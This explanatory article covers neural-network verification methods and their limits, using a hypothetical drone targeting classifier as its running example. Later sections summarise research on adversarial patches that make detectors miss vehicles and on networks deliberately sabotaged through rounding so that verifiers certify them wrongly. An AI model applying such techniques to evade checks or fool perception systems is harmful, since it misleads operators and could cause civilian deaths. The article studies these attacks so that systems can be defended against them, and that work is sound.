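To turn the puzzle into a network, give each variable an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 − A. A clause with alternatives p, q and r becomes

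1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r).

If all three alternatives are 0, the ReLU gives 1 and the clause scores 0. If any alternative is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and the clause scores 1. The network's output y is the sum of the clause scores, so y = 3 exactly when the puzzle is solved. Setting A to true and the rest to false gives 3. Setting A and C to true gives 2, since the second clause fails.

A verifier that proves y never reaches 3 has shown that the puzzle has no solution, and any counterexample it finds is a solution. The translation adds only a few neurons per clause, so a puzzle with a thousand clauses becomes a network of modest size.

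A real network also accepts fractions, which creates a loophole. If every input is 0.5, the alternatives in each clause add up to 1.5, every clause scores 1, and the network reports success even for an impossible puzzle. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit to each input that was supposed to exclude values in the middle, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it lets them through. Their replacement computes

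ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Requiring this to be 0 for every input closes the loophole.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the argument, which says that finding a counterexample is in NP. A problem is in NP if a short piece of evidence lets someone check a "yes" answer quickly. A counterexample looks like such evidence, but Katz and colleagues had not shown that its numbers could always be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given that list, one linear program finds a suitable input if there is one. With both repairs, finding a counterexample is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the undecided ReLUs, since with a fixed number of ReLUs verification takes only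 polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

### What the hardness result implies

Most researchers believe that no algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time. This conjecture was still unproved in late November (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). Anthropic and OpenAI had just released proofs of an algebraic relative of it, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* as a long-standing "warmup" for the main problem. If the conjecture is true, every sound and complete verifier (one that makes no mistakes and settles every case given enough time) is slow on some networks.

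Simplifying the network doesn't remove these bad cases. Sälzer and Lange found that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks with only three different weight values. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the single-layer result to any input region with some volume, including the small boxes used in robustness claims. Froese and colleagues show that listing all the pieces is close to the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that 3-SAT takes exponential time). They also prove that it is NP-hard to approximate a network's largest output to within any fixed factor.

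Worst-case results based on networks that encode logic puzzles can be misleading, because nobody trains a network to do that. The simplex method for linear programs, for example, is slow on specially built examples but fast in practice, and one explanation is that small random changes to the numbers destroy the bad examples. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that adding random noise to every weight cannot alone make exact verification fast for every starting network, unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms. The proof uses puzzles in which either all the clauses can be true together or every assignment of true and false values leaves at least a tenth of them false. In the corresponding networks, the gap between the two outcomes grows with the number of clauses, and a small fixed amount of noise almost never obscures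 it.

Soltanalian says the theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The hardness results are strong evidence that no verifier is fast on every network, but they don't predict how long a particular network will take, which someone has to find out by running a verifier on it.

### Reluplex: split only when necessary

Katz and colleagues built a solver, also called Reluplex, that postpones splitting for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, which gives every variable a trial value and then repeatedly corrects whichever value breaks a constraint. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, the total going in and the output coming out, and lets them disagree for a while. It works roughly as follows:

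1. Write down the network's equations, the limits on the inputs, and the condition that a counterexample would have to meet.
2. If a variable is outside its limits, change it, and adjust other variables so that the equations still hold.
3. If every variable is within its limits but some ReLU's output doesn't match its input, correct one of the two and go back to step 2.
4. If the same ReLU has needed repeated corrections (five, in the experiments), split it and treat the on and off cases separately.
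5. Stop with a counterexample if everything fits, or with a proof if every branch ends in a contradiction.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce a y between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0. Reluplex raises y to 0.5, which requires raising the output of the first ReLU to 0.5. That output no longer matches the ReLU's input, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, which also sets x to 0.5. The input of the second ReLU becomes −0.5, which correctly gives 0. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting either ReLU.

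Reluplex also tightens the limits on variables as it goes, which can show whether a ReLU is on or off without a split. In the worked example, a counterexample needs y > 3. Since h₂ is at most 2, h₁ must be more than 1, so the first ReLU has to be on. By the same reasoning, the second has to be on too. With both on, y = 2x₁, which cannot exceed 2. This contradicts y > 3, so the claim is proved without splitting.

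This works well on some real problems. Katz and colleagues proved the ACAS Xu rule about an aircraft approaching from almost dead ahead for all 42 networks to which it applied. The proofs took just under eight hours of computing and about 52,000 splits, an average of about 1,200 for each network of 300 ReLUs. They found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to decide the rest.

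Other properties of equally large networks took far longer. A rule about distant, slower aircraft needed 1.5 million splits and more than four days for 41 networks, and the solver timed out on four more. For one robustness claim, widening the permitted change to each input from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the time from 6 seconds to about four hours. A wider range of inputs leaves more ReLUs undecided, so a network's size alone doesn't reliably predict how long a proof will take.

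### CROWN: replace each ReLU with straight lines

Much faster methods give up on exact answers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced one called CROWN, which encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If interval arithmetic or a similar method has shown that a ReLU's total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

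αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and passes above the corner in the middle.

In the worked example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting the two totals gives:

- h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1
- h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1
- y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This proves the claim without splitting anything. Unlike intervals, the lines show how each neuron depends on x₂, so x₂ cancels when the program adds them.

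In a deeper network, CROWN starts with the formula for the output and works backwards one layer at a time. To get an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU raises the output, and with its lower line if the ReLU lowers the output. The result is a linear formula in the inputs alone, and its largest value over a box is easy to find.

The bounding lines leave a gap at each undecided ReLU. When z is 0 in the example, the true output is 0 but the upper line gives 1. These gaps can add up through the layers until the final bound is useless. They shrink when the range of z shrinks, which is another reason small boxes are easier. The advantage is speed. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. By their account, Reluplex could take several hours to find the exact smallest change that fools a network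 with 300 neurons. CROWN can be fast without contradicting the hardness results because it doesn't guarantee how close its bounds are to the true values.

### Branch-and-bound: combine the two

If the claim were y ≤ 2.5, the linear bound of 3 would be too weak to prove it. Branch-and-bound starts with bounds that are quick to compute and splits the inputs only where those bounds fail to prove the claim. It repeatedly picks a region of inputs, divides it, computes a bound for each part, and discards any part whose bound satisfies the claim. Meanwhile, it tests individual inputs to look for a counterexample.

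To prove that y ≤ 2.5, the program first computes a bound over the whole square. The bound is 3, which is too high, so the program splits on whether h₁ is on or off. Where h₁ is off, y equals h₂, which is at most 2, so that part needs no more work. Where h₁ is on, the linear bound is still 3, so the program splits on h₂. The exact maximum of y is 2 in both new parts, which completes the proof. The proof took three final cases instead of four because the program never had to split on h₂ where h₁ was off. In a large network, this method avoids far more cases. If a bound succeeds after 20 splits with 280 undecided ReLUs left, it covers up to 2²⁸⁰ on/off combinations in one step.

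*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of this scheme, differing in how they chose the next region, divided it and computed the bounds. A program can divide the inputs, for instance by halving the range of one aircraft's speed. This suits networks with a handful of inputs, but halving the range of each pixel in a picture would produce far too many regions. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues made progress on image networks by splitting ReLUs instead.

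Each split adds information that the bounds ought to use, and the original CROWN method could not use it. Suppose both ReLUs in the example are on, and the program wants a lower bound on y = 2x₁. Over the whole square the lowest value is −2. But in this region x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot be negative, so for any β₁ and β₂ that are zero or more,

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the right-hand side is 0, which is the correct minimum. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a verifier that uses this idea and searches automatically for good values of β. Poor values give a loose bound but never a false one, so the search can stop at any point. The calculation runs well on graphics processors, and on a common set of image benchmarks it made branch-and-bound up to a thousand times faster than versions that solved a full linear program for each region.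 The winner of the 2026 verification competition still combines CROWN-style bounds with branch-and-bound.

### What "unknown" means

Apart from splitting, the main choice is how much precision to buy. On the worked example, whose true maximum is 2, the methods give these results:

| Method | Upper bound on y | Is y ≤ 3? | Is y ≤ 2.5? | Is y ≤ 1.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
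| Linear bounds | 3 | proved | unknown | unknown |
| Branch-and-bound, run to the end | 2 | proved | proved | false |

Linear bounds return "unknown" both for y ≤ 2.5, which is true, and for y ≤ 1.9, which is false. "Unknown" means only that the method's bound was too loose to decide whether the claim is true, so it should not count as a weak pass or as evidence of a fault.

Given unlimited time, a complete verifier never has to answer "unknown", because its bounds are exact once it has split every undecided ReLU. In practice it reaches a time limit, and the user learns no more about the claim than from "unknown". The scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues describe treat the two outcomes the same. Both earn nothing, while a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which discourages guessing.

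An engineer who gets "unknown" for a launcher-finder can allow more time, use tighter bounds, settle for a claim about a smaller box, or change the network. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) suggest designing networks with verification in mind. In their early experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones. Smaller networks are usually easier to verify too. The ACAS Xu developers had divided their system into 45 small networks because of hardware limits, and this also made the proofs easier. But Kuper and colleagues acknowledge that smaller networks may be less accurate, so the developers of a launcher-finder might have to accept more mistakes in order to prove more about their network.

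## What can today's verification tools prove?

Nine years after Reluplex, verifiers settle in seconds some questions that took it days. The best public record of what they can do comes from an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In 2026 eleven teams entered thirteen tools, which the organisers ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance is a network, a property to check and a time limit. Instances are grouped into benchmarks, and the people who propose a benchmark choose its time limits, which normally total at most six hours. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the limits averaged a little over two minutes per instance.

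The winner was α,β-CROWN, which builds on the CROWN and Beta-CROWN methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, it solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers counted one of its answers as incorrect, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect answers, and a newcomer called Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Verifiers can have bugs like any other program, but the competition doesn't yet require them to output a proof that a separate program could check, as Isabelle/HOL did for seL4. The organisers hope to require this eventually.

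The 94% is a contest score, not a success rate for real systems. Researchers supply the questions, and often the same researchers build the tools. The winning team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. Almost a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without those, the winner's rate is 91%. Some designers removed the easiest cases from their image benchmarks, which lowers the rate. The instances closest to industrial use are probably those from Collins Aerospace, which involve predicting when aircraft parts will wear out, and none of them concerns a weapon.

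### Four benchmarks up close

The oldest benchmark has 186 claims about the 300-neuron ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, including some that Reluplex could not prove or disprove. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per claim, and the winner took about two seconds for many of the proofs. Of the 186 claims, 47 were false. Some of these may not be design faults, because the benchmark checks four of the properties on all 45 networks, including some to which Katz and colleagues had not applied them. The winner also found a counterexample to every claim in a separate set of 50 monotonicity claims about ACAS Xu networks.

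The benchmark that most resembles target detection uses a cut-down version of YOLOv2, a program that draws labelled boxes around objects in a picture. Its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and shrank the pictures to 52 × 52 pixels. The winning tool proved 66 of 72 claims. Each claim is that, however the picture changes within the permitted range, at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A proof shows that the program won't lose the object within that range, but the program could still draw a second box around something that isn't there, which in a weapon could lead to a civilian's death.

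A third benchmark, MetaRoom, tests networks that sort indoor objects into 20 classes as the camera moves. This seems closer to a drone's situation than independent changes to pixels, but the permitted movements are tiny. For example, the camera may move forwards or backwards by only a hundred-thousandth of a metre, which is less than the width of a human hair. The winning tool solved 99 of 100 instances. Since each proof of this kind covers 0.00002 metres, covering one metre of travel along one line in one scene would take 50,000 successful proofs.

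VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, is by far the largest of the four, with 138 million parameters. Its 18 instances allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values (three colours for each of 224 × 224 pixels). The winner proved all 18 claims, within time limits averaging 20 minutes. Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the permitted changes. Without it, nobody can judge how much the proofs show, because small enough changes can be easy to verify even in a network this large.

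When the ranges are wider, the claims to be proved are often false. One benchmark has three road-sign classifiers, two of which correctly label more than 95% of German signs in ordinary tests. No tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 robustness claims. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of them and left nine undecided.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Ordinary training improves the network's scores on each training picture. Certified training also improves the worst scores that a bounding method allows anywhere in the box around that picture.

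The two-pixel network shows the difference. For the picture (0.5, 0.5), the lorry score beats the launcher score by 0.95. Over the box with ε = 0.1, interval arithmetic guarantees a lead of only 0.05. Ordinary training would see little left to fix here, but certified training would adjust the weights to widen the 0.05. One current method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

(1 − α) × (error on the worst altered picture a search finds) + α × (worst-case error the intervals allow).

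A larger α makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate, because the intervals are pessimistic and the network has to become simpler to satisfy them.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen trained six networks with this method and used α,β-CROWN to check each on 10,000 test pictures, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, including cars, lorries, ships and aircraft. TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. The last column follows from the other three by subtraction:

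| Pictures and permitted change | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided | Correct, but a small change breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |

A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range, and a passing cloud can easily change a scene by more. To get guarantees at that size, the developer accepts a classifier that labels only about 57% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with well over 95% for networks trained only for accuracy. About 35.5% of all the test pictures get a correct label that comes with a proof.

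These figures are discouraging for vehicle recognition. CIFAR-10 is easier than most military tasks because every picture shows one centred object from ten known classes, with no camouflage. It has no class for people. Its small pictures are less unrealistic than they seem, since a distant vehicle in an aerial picture may cover no more pixels than a whole CIFAR-10 photograph. But an analyst would want to tell a launcher from a crane, and CIFAR-10 uses broad classes such as lorry and frog.

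### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from the original network without analysing the network's arithmetic. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the share of copies that get each answer can't change much either.

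Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the exact limit in 2019. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives its most common answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, R is about 0.64.

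The formula requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes smaller than 0.5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 input values, a change of 0.5 is about a third of one brightness level per value.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the certifier estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a one-in-a-thousand risk that a certificate is wrong. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a drone that ran the original network once per picture would not have it. Running the network even a few hundred times per picture would burden a small onboard computer.

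Some verifiers now offer a weaker guarantee for networks that are too large for proof. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode that samples permitted inputs and bounds the outputs using conformal inference, a statistical method. The paper applies it to large networks that label every pixel of a lung X-ray. Smoothing covers every input within the radius, with a small risk that the whole guarantee is wrong. The conformal guarantee is about randomly drawn inputs, so it allows rare counterexamples like the narrow spike in the last section. That may be good enough for X-rays, but an enemy would search for those counterexamples instead of choosing inputs at random.

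The same tool can also prove claims about a network whose weights have changed, as they do when the network is compressed to fit a drone's chip. It proved that a network for reading handwritten digits would still give the right answer on 69 of 100 pictures if one layer's weights changed by as much as rounding to 8 bits would cause. An earlier method proved this for 13. The proofs don't yet model the rounded arithmetic that such a chip would do.

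### Networks that steer

Most VNN-COMP problems concern a single run of a network. When a network steers a vehicle, each output changes the vehicle's position and therefore the next input. A verifier must compute every state the vehicle could reach after one step, feed that set back into the network, and repeat. Each step adds some slack to the bounds, which accumulates.

A related contest, ARCH-COMP, covers these closed loops. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) tried four tools on the same 12 control problems as in 2025 and got essentially the same verdicts. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs. In one problem, a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons has to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. All four tools proved that it does, each in about three seconds or less.

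Other problems are much harder. One tool took 33 seconds to prove that a small quadrotor would reach a set height and stay there. Another took almost an hour after dividing the starting positions into 1,024 boxes, and a third could prove the claim only for a starting range a hundredth as wide. No tool could prove that a docking spacecraft would keep to its speed limit for 40 seconds, although simulations suggested that it would. Training a controller on whole sets of inputs also helps here. For a robot steering round an obstacle, the tool CORA verified a controller trained this way in 2 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for an ordinary one.

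The tools can also show that a system is unsafe. VerticalCAS is a set of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The tools found that two of the four initial descent rates lead to a near-collision, even when the pilot responds with moderate acceleration.

All these controllers receive a few measured quantities, such as speed and distance, but a drone in its final approach receives pictures. Some VNN-COMP designers put a second network in front of the controller to draw the camera's view from a few numbers, which lets them state a property in physical units. In a benchmark about taxiing aircraft, the inputs are the aircraft's position and heading plus two numbers that vary the surroundings, and nine tools solved all 60 instances. However, the proofs cover only pictures that the second network can draw, and nobody has proved that those match what a real camera would see.

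### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to bound because they multiply variable quantities together instead of only adding weighted inputs. VNN-COMP includes two small transformers, with two or three layers, that classify CIFAR-10 pictures with about 60% accuracy. For changes of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 claims. Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 and topped that benchmark. There is reason to doubt this result, because the benchmark's designers had removed almost every claim with a known counterexample, so a program that always returned "proved" would have scored the same. ACT also solved only a quarter of the instances on a benchmark of more conventional image networks.

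For text, even stating the set of inputs is difficult. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten. A verifier that treats the model as a black box would have to try them all in the worst case, so a practical proof needs a set of texts with some structure the verifier can use, such as all texts that match a given pattern.

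Researchers can prove some properties of parts of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds on attention in the first two of the twelve layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier word. The bounds hold for small numerical changes around five sample texts, and they don't establish what the model will write.

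Tools can also prove properties of a small network attached to a language model, as with the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP. The language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the small network uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew a box around the resulting numbers, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning tool settled all 1,080 cases and found that the classifier failed in 662. Some of the counterexamples may be points that no real sentence produces. The proofs start from the 30 numbers, so they don't cover rewordings that the language model places outside the box.

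Verifiers may be able to handle larger networks by working on them in pieces. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong splits a network into parts, proves that one part's output stays within certain limits, and assumes those limits when verifying the next part. Tested on 140 properties of seven networks, the method proved nearly seven times as many as leading verifiers did. Language models such as the one in Maven are still far larger than any network in these experiments.

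### What AI changes

AI is already making verifiers easier to build. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was new that year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no incorrect answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) had ranked NeuralSAT and PyRAT second and third, and Vibecheck beat both in 2026. It also beat nnenum, an older tool from the same laboratory as Vibecheck, which came eleventh.

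Bak helps to organise the competition and knows the field well, and Vibecheck mostly combines published methods, so a novice with the same coding agent might not have done as well. Many of the benchmarks had also been public since earlier years. Even so, two people and an AI overtook tools that specialist groups had developed for years. AI will probably improve the algorithms too.

Proofs about ordinary programs are also getting easier to produce. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives AI success rates of 27% with Lean, 44% with Rust and 82% with Dafny, which are languages for writing programs or proofs that a computer can check. The speaker expected these rates to rise soon.

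Better proof search can help only when the claim is true and precisely stated. In the 8/255 row of the table, the verifier left 1.34% of the pictures undecided, so a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy from 35.49% to at most 36.83%. The other failures are the network's errors, which a better verifier can't fix. Better verifiers could help more with the wider network at 2/255, where 14.33% of the pictures are undecided. AI may also find ways to train networks that are both accurate and robust, which would matter more than faster proofs.

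None of this produces the missing specification. People who prove ordinary code correct face a mild form of the problem, because the statement they prove may differ from what the programmer meant. *New open tool*, a newsletter about verified programming, calls this the "intent gap" and presents a tool called claimcheck to detect it. A language model translates the formal statement into English without seeing the original requirement, then compares the two. This could catch a no-strike rule in which distance is measured from the drone instead of the aim point. It can't help with "flag only missile launchers", because that requirement has no adequate formal statement to translate.

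An engineer could use another network as the specification. The competition's new format for writing properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows claims about two networks, for example that a small onboard classifier always agrees with a larger, more accurate one. Proving this would help a developer who has to shrink a network to fit on a drone. But if the larger network mistakes a crane for a launcher, the proof guarantees that the smaller one will too.

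## Why does a proof about a network not cover the weapon in the field?

Suppose a verifier has proved that the launcher-finding network is robust around every picture in a test set. The proof covers the network's formula and weights, and only for inputs close to those pictures. On a drone in the field, the chip rounds the network's calculations, the camera may be looking through smoke, other software uses the network's output, and an enemy wants the system to fail. Any of these can cause mistakes that the proof doesn't rule out, though engineers can deal with some much more easily than others.

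### Rounding on the chip

Verifiers usually prove claims about the network's exact formula, but chips keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. The answer can therefore depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums into parts that run at the same time, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

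Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that small rounding errors can invalidate a proof. They tested MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to be complete, on networks trained to resist small changes to pictures. For some pictures, MIPVerify certified that no permitted change could alter the network's answer, but they found one that did. They repeated this for five standard ways of running the same network, on ordinary processors and Nvidia graphics chips, with a separate search for each because the rounding errors differed. The failures occurred where the certified claim was only just true in exact arithmetic. When they could also choose the network, they obtained false certifications from CROWN, another verifier.

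In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact formula, and practically sound if they hold for whatever the deployed machine computes. To test practical soundness, the researchers built networks for reading handwritten digits that work normally on some machines and fail on others. One network got 98.11% of the test digits right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

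All eight verifiers tested missed a fault of this kind, and all eight missed another that only a rare order of addition would trigger. When a wider range of orders could trigger the fault, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono caught it, but MIPVerify, MN-BaB, Beta-CROWN and GCP-CROWN did not. Every verifier caught the easiest case, a network whose accuracy on one graphics chip went from 0.11% to 98.11% just because it processed ten pictures at a time instead of one.

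These networks were sabotaged, and rounding is very unlikely to ruin an honestly trained network in this way. The main danger is that a supplier or intruder tampers with a network before someone verifies it. In an honestly trained network, rounding is a risk only for pictures near the edge of what the verifier could prove.

Developers can probably close most of this gap. Jia and Rinard recommend modelling the rounding or using networks that avoid this kind of arithmetic. Szász and colleagues think a practically sound verifier would have to know the precision and order of operations on the actual machine, which is far easier if the machine always works the same way. A drone with one onboard chip could meet that condition more easily than a targeting program on shared servers, where the hardware and workload keep changing.

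### Pictures outside the proof

A robustness proof covers only images whose pixel values are all close to those of one known picture. A second photograph of the same launcher, taken a minute later from a slightly different angle, will almost certainly fall outside that range, because moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change a pixel from dark to bright. Running the verifier again on the new photograph could show that small changes don't alter the network's answer, but not that the answer is correct.

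Confidence in the network's answers to new photographs therefore depends on how closely those photographs resemble the ones its developers used. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. Let x be the picture and y its correct label. In a covariate shift, the mix of pictures, p(x), changes, for example because of snow or a new camera. In a label shift, each class looks the same but its frequency, p(y), changes. For example, launchers might make up half the vehicles in the test set but only one in a thousand at the front.

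In a concept shift, the pictures stay the same but the correct label for a given picture, p(y|x), changes. If an army starts moving its soldiers in civilian lorries, the correct label for a picture of a lorry may change from "protected" to "attackable". Neither a better camera nor a more robust network would reveal this.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO measured how camouflage affects a detector of military vehicles. They trained the detector on 360 photographs of 15 vehicle types without camouflage, then tested it on real photographs of seven of those types. Mean average precision, which scores both labelling and box placement on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most, to 54.1, followed by netting,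 to 60.4. Multi-spectral camouflage, which changed the vehicle's surface more than its outline, lowered it to 75.4.

Most of these were close-up photographs taken from the ground, and the vehicles were still clearly visible. The difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. Confusing them can matter a great deal, since the seven types included the German Leopard 2 tank and the Russian T-90. The camouflaged test set had only 303 pictures and Stein and colleagues tried only one detector, so the size of the drop may not be the same for a drone's camera. However, fewer of a vehicle's identifying details are visible from high above.

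Developers can look for some of these losses in advance. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and Bastian (2025) created six sets of simulated aerial pictures, each with different weather, and trained a detector on each so that others can measure how well it performs on the rest. This helps only with conditions that somebody thought to simulate. Software can also watch for shift during operation, but *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) stresses that such software takes time to reach a decision. The launcher-finder keeps labelling unfamiliar pictures in the meantime.

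### Deliberate deception

Camouflage netting is meant to hide a vehicle from both people and machines, but researchers have also designed printed patterns that make a detector miss a car any person would notice. The usual robustness proof doesn't cover these patterns, because it applies only when no pixel changes by more than a small amount, and a printed sheet changes a few pixels a great deal.

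The evidence on how well such patterns work outdoors is mixed. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) had full knowledge of the detector they were trying to fool. In digital tests, their best patch arrangement cut the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present by 85.51% on average. A different arrangement worked best in physical tests, so a developer who tests only digitally may prepare for the wrong attack.

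In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) photographed printed decals from above and detected no effect. Their trial was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate their simulations had predicted, since it showed only that the rate was no more than 13.3%. They also found that much of the apparent success against detectors would have occurred with any object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. By contrast, *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a way to train more resistant detectors, reports a physical pattern nearly as effective as the digital version.

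For now, the evidence that ordinary camouflage can fool a network is stronger than the evidence for specially designed patterns. An enemy can cover a launcher with branches without knowing anything about the network, and the TNO results suggest that this may work quite well. An enemy can also set up a decoy that looks like a launcher. A strike on the decoy wastes a missile, and may kill people if the decoy stands beside a house.

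### Errors in the rest of the system

After the launcher-finder labels a vehicle, other programs locate it on a map, track it from frame to frame, and look up what is known about the site. A language model may then write the summary that an officer reads. If each of these five stages is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 90% of the time.

Extra sensors can reduce errors, but how much they help also depends on whether they fail independently. If two sensors each miss one launcher in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same launcher only once in 10,000. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes this standard calculation and the independence it requires. If every miss happens because the same smoke blinds both sensors, they will still both miss one launcher in 100.

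Software can also make one error look like several pieces of evidence. Suppose the detector labels a crane as a launcher. The tracking program keeps that label, and the database stores it as a sighting. The language model might then write that a detection, a track and a database record all point to a launcher. The officer would have three reports of the same mistake, even though every program may have met its own specification.

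This problem also affects proofs about later stages. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that any system acting in the world needs a model of its surroundings to decide what to do. The paper sets out the view that nobody can assure the accuracy of this model when machine-learned perception builds it.

### After an update

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights. Retraining normally changes every weight, usually by more than the proofs for compressed networks allow, so the engineer has to verify the network again from the start.

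Stein and colleagues retrained their detector to cope with camouflage, using image-editing AI to add branches and nets to training photographs. The version with the best overall score improved from 54.1 to 74.2 on foliage and from 60.4 to 74.8 on netting. On multi-spectral camouflage it dropped from 75.4 to 70.9, although scores varied enough between training runs that this may have been chance. Another version reached 79.8 on multi-spectral camouflage. Its score on all camouflaged pictures was 64.9, compared with the first version's 69.9, so an army choosing between them would have to guess which camouflage the enemy will use.

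Some updates undermine the proof without changing the network's weights. A new chip may round numbers differently, and a new camera may produce pictures unlike those in the tests. The supplier of the language model may replace it with a version that summarises the same reports differently.

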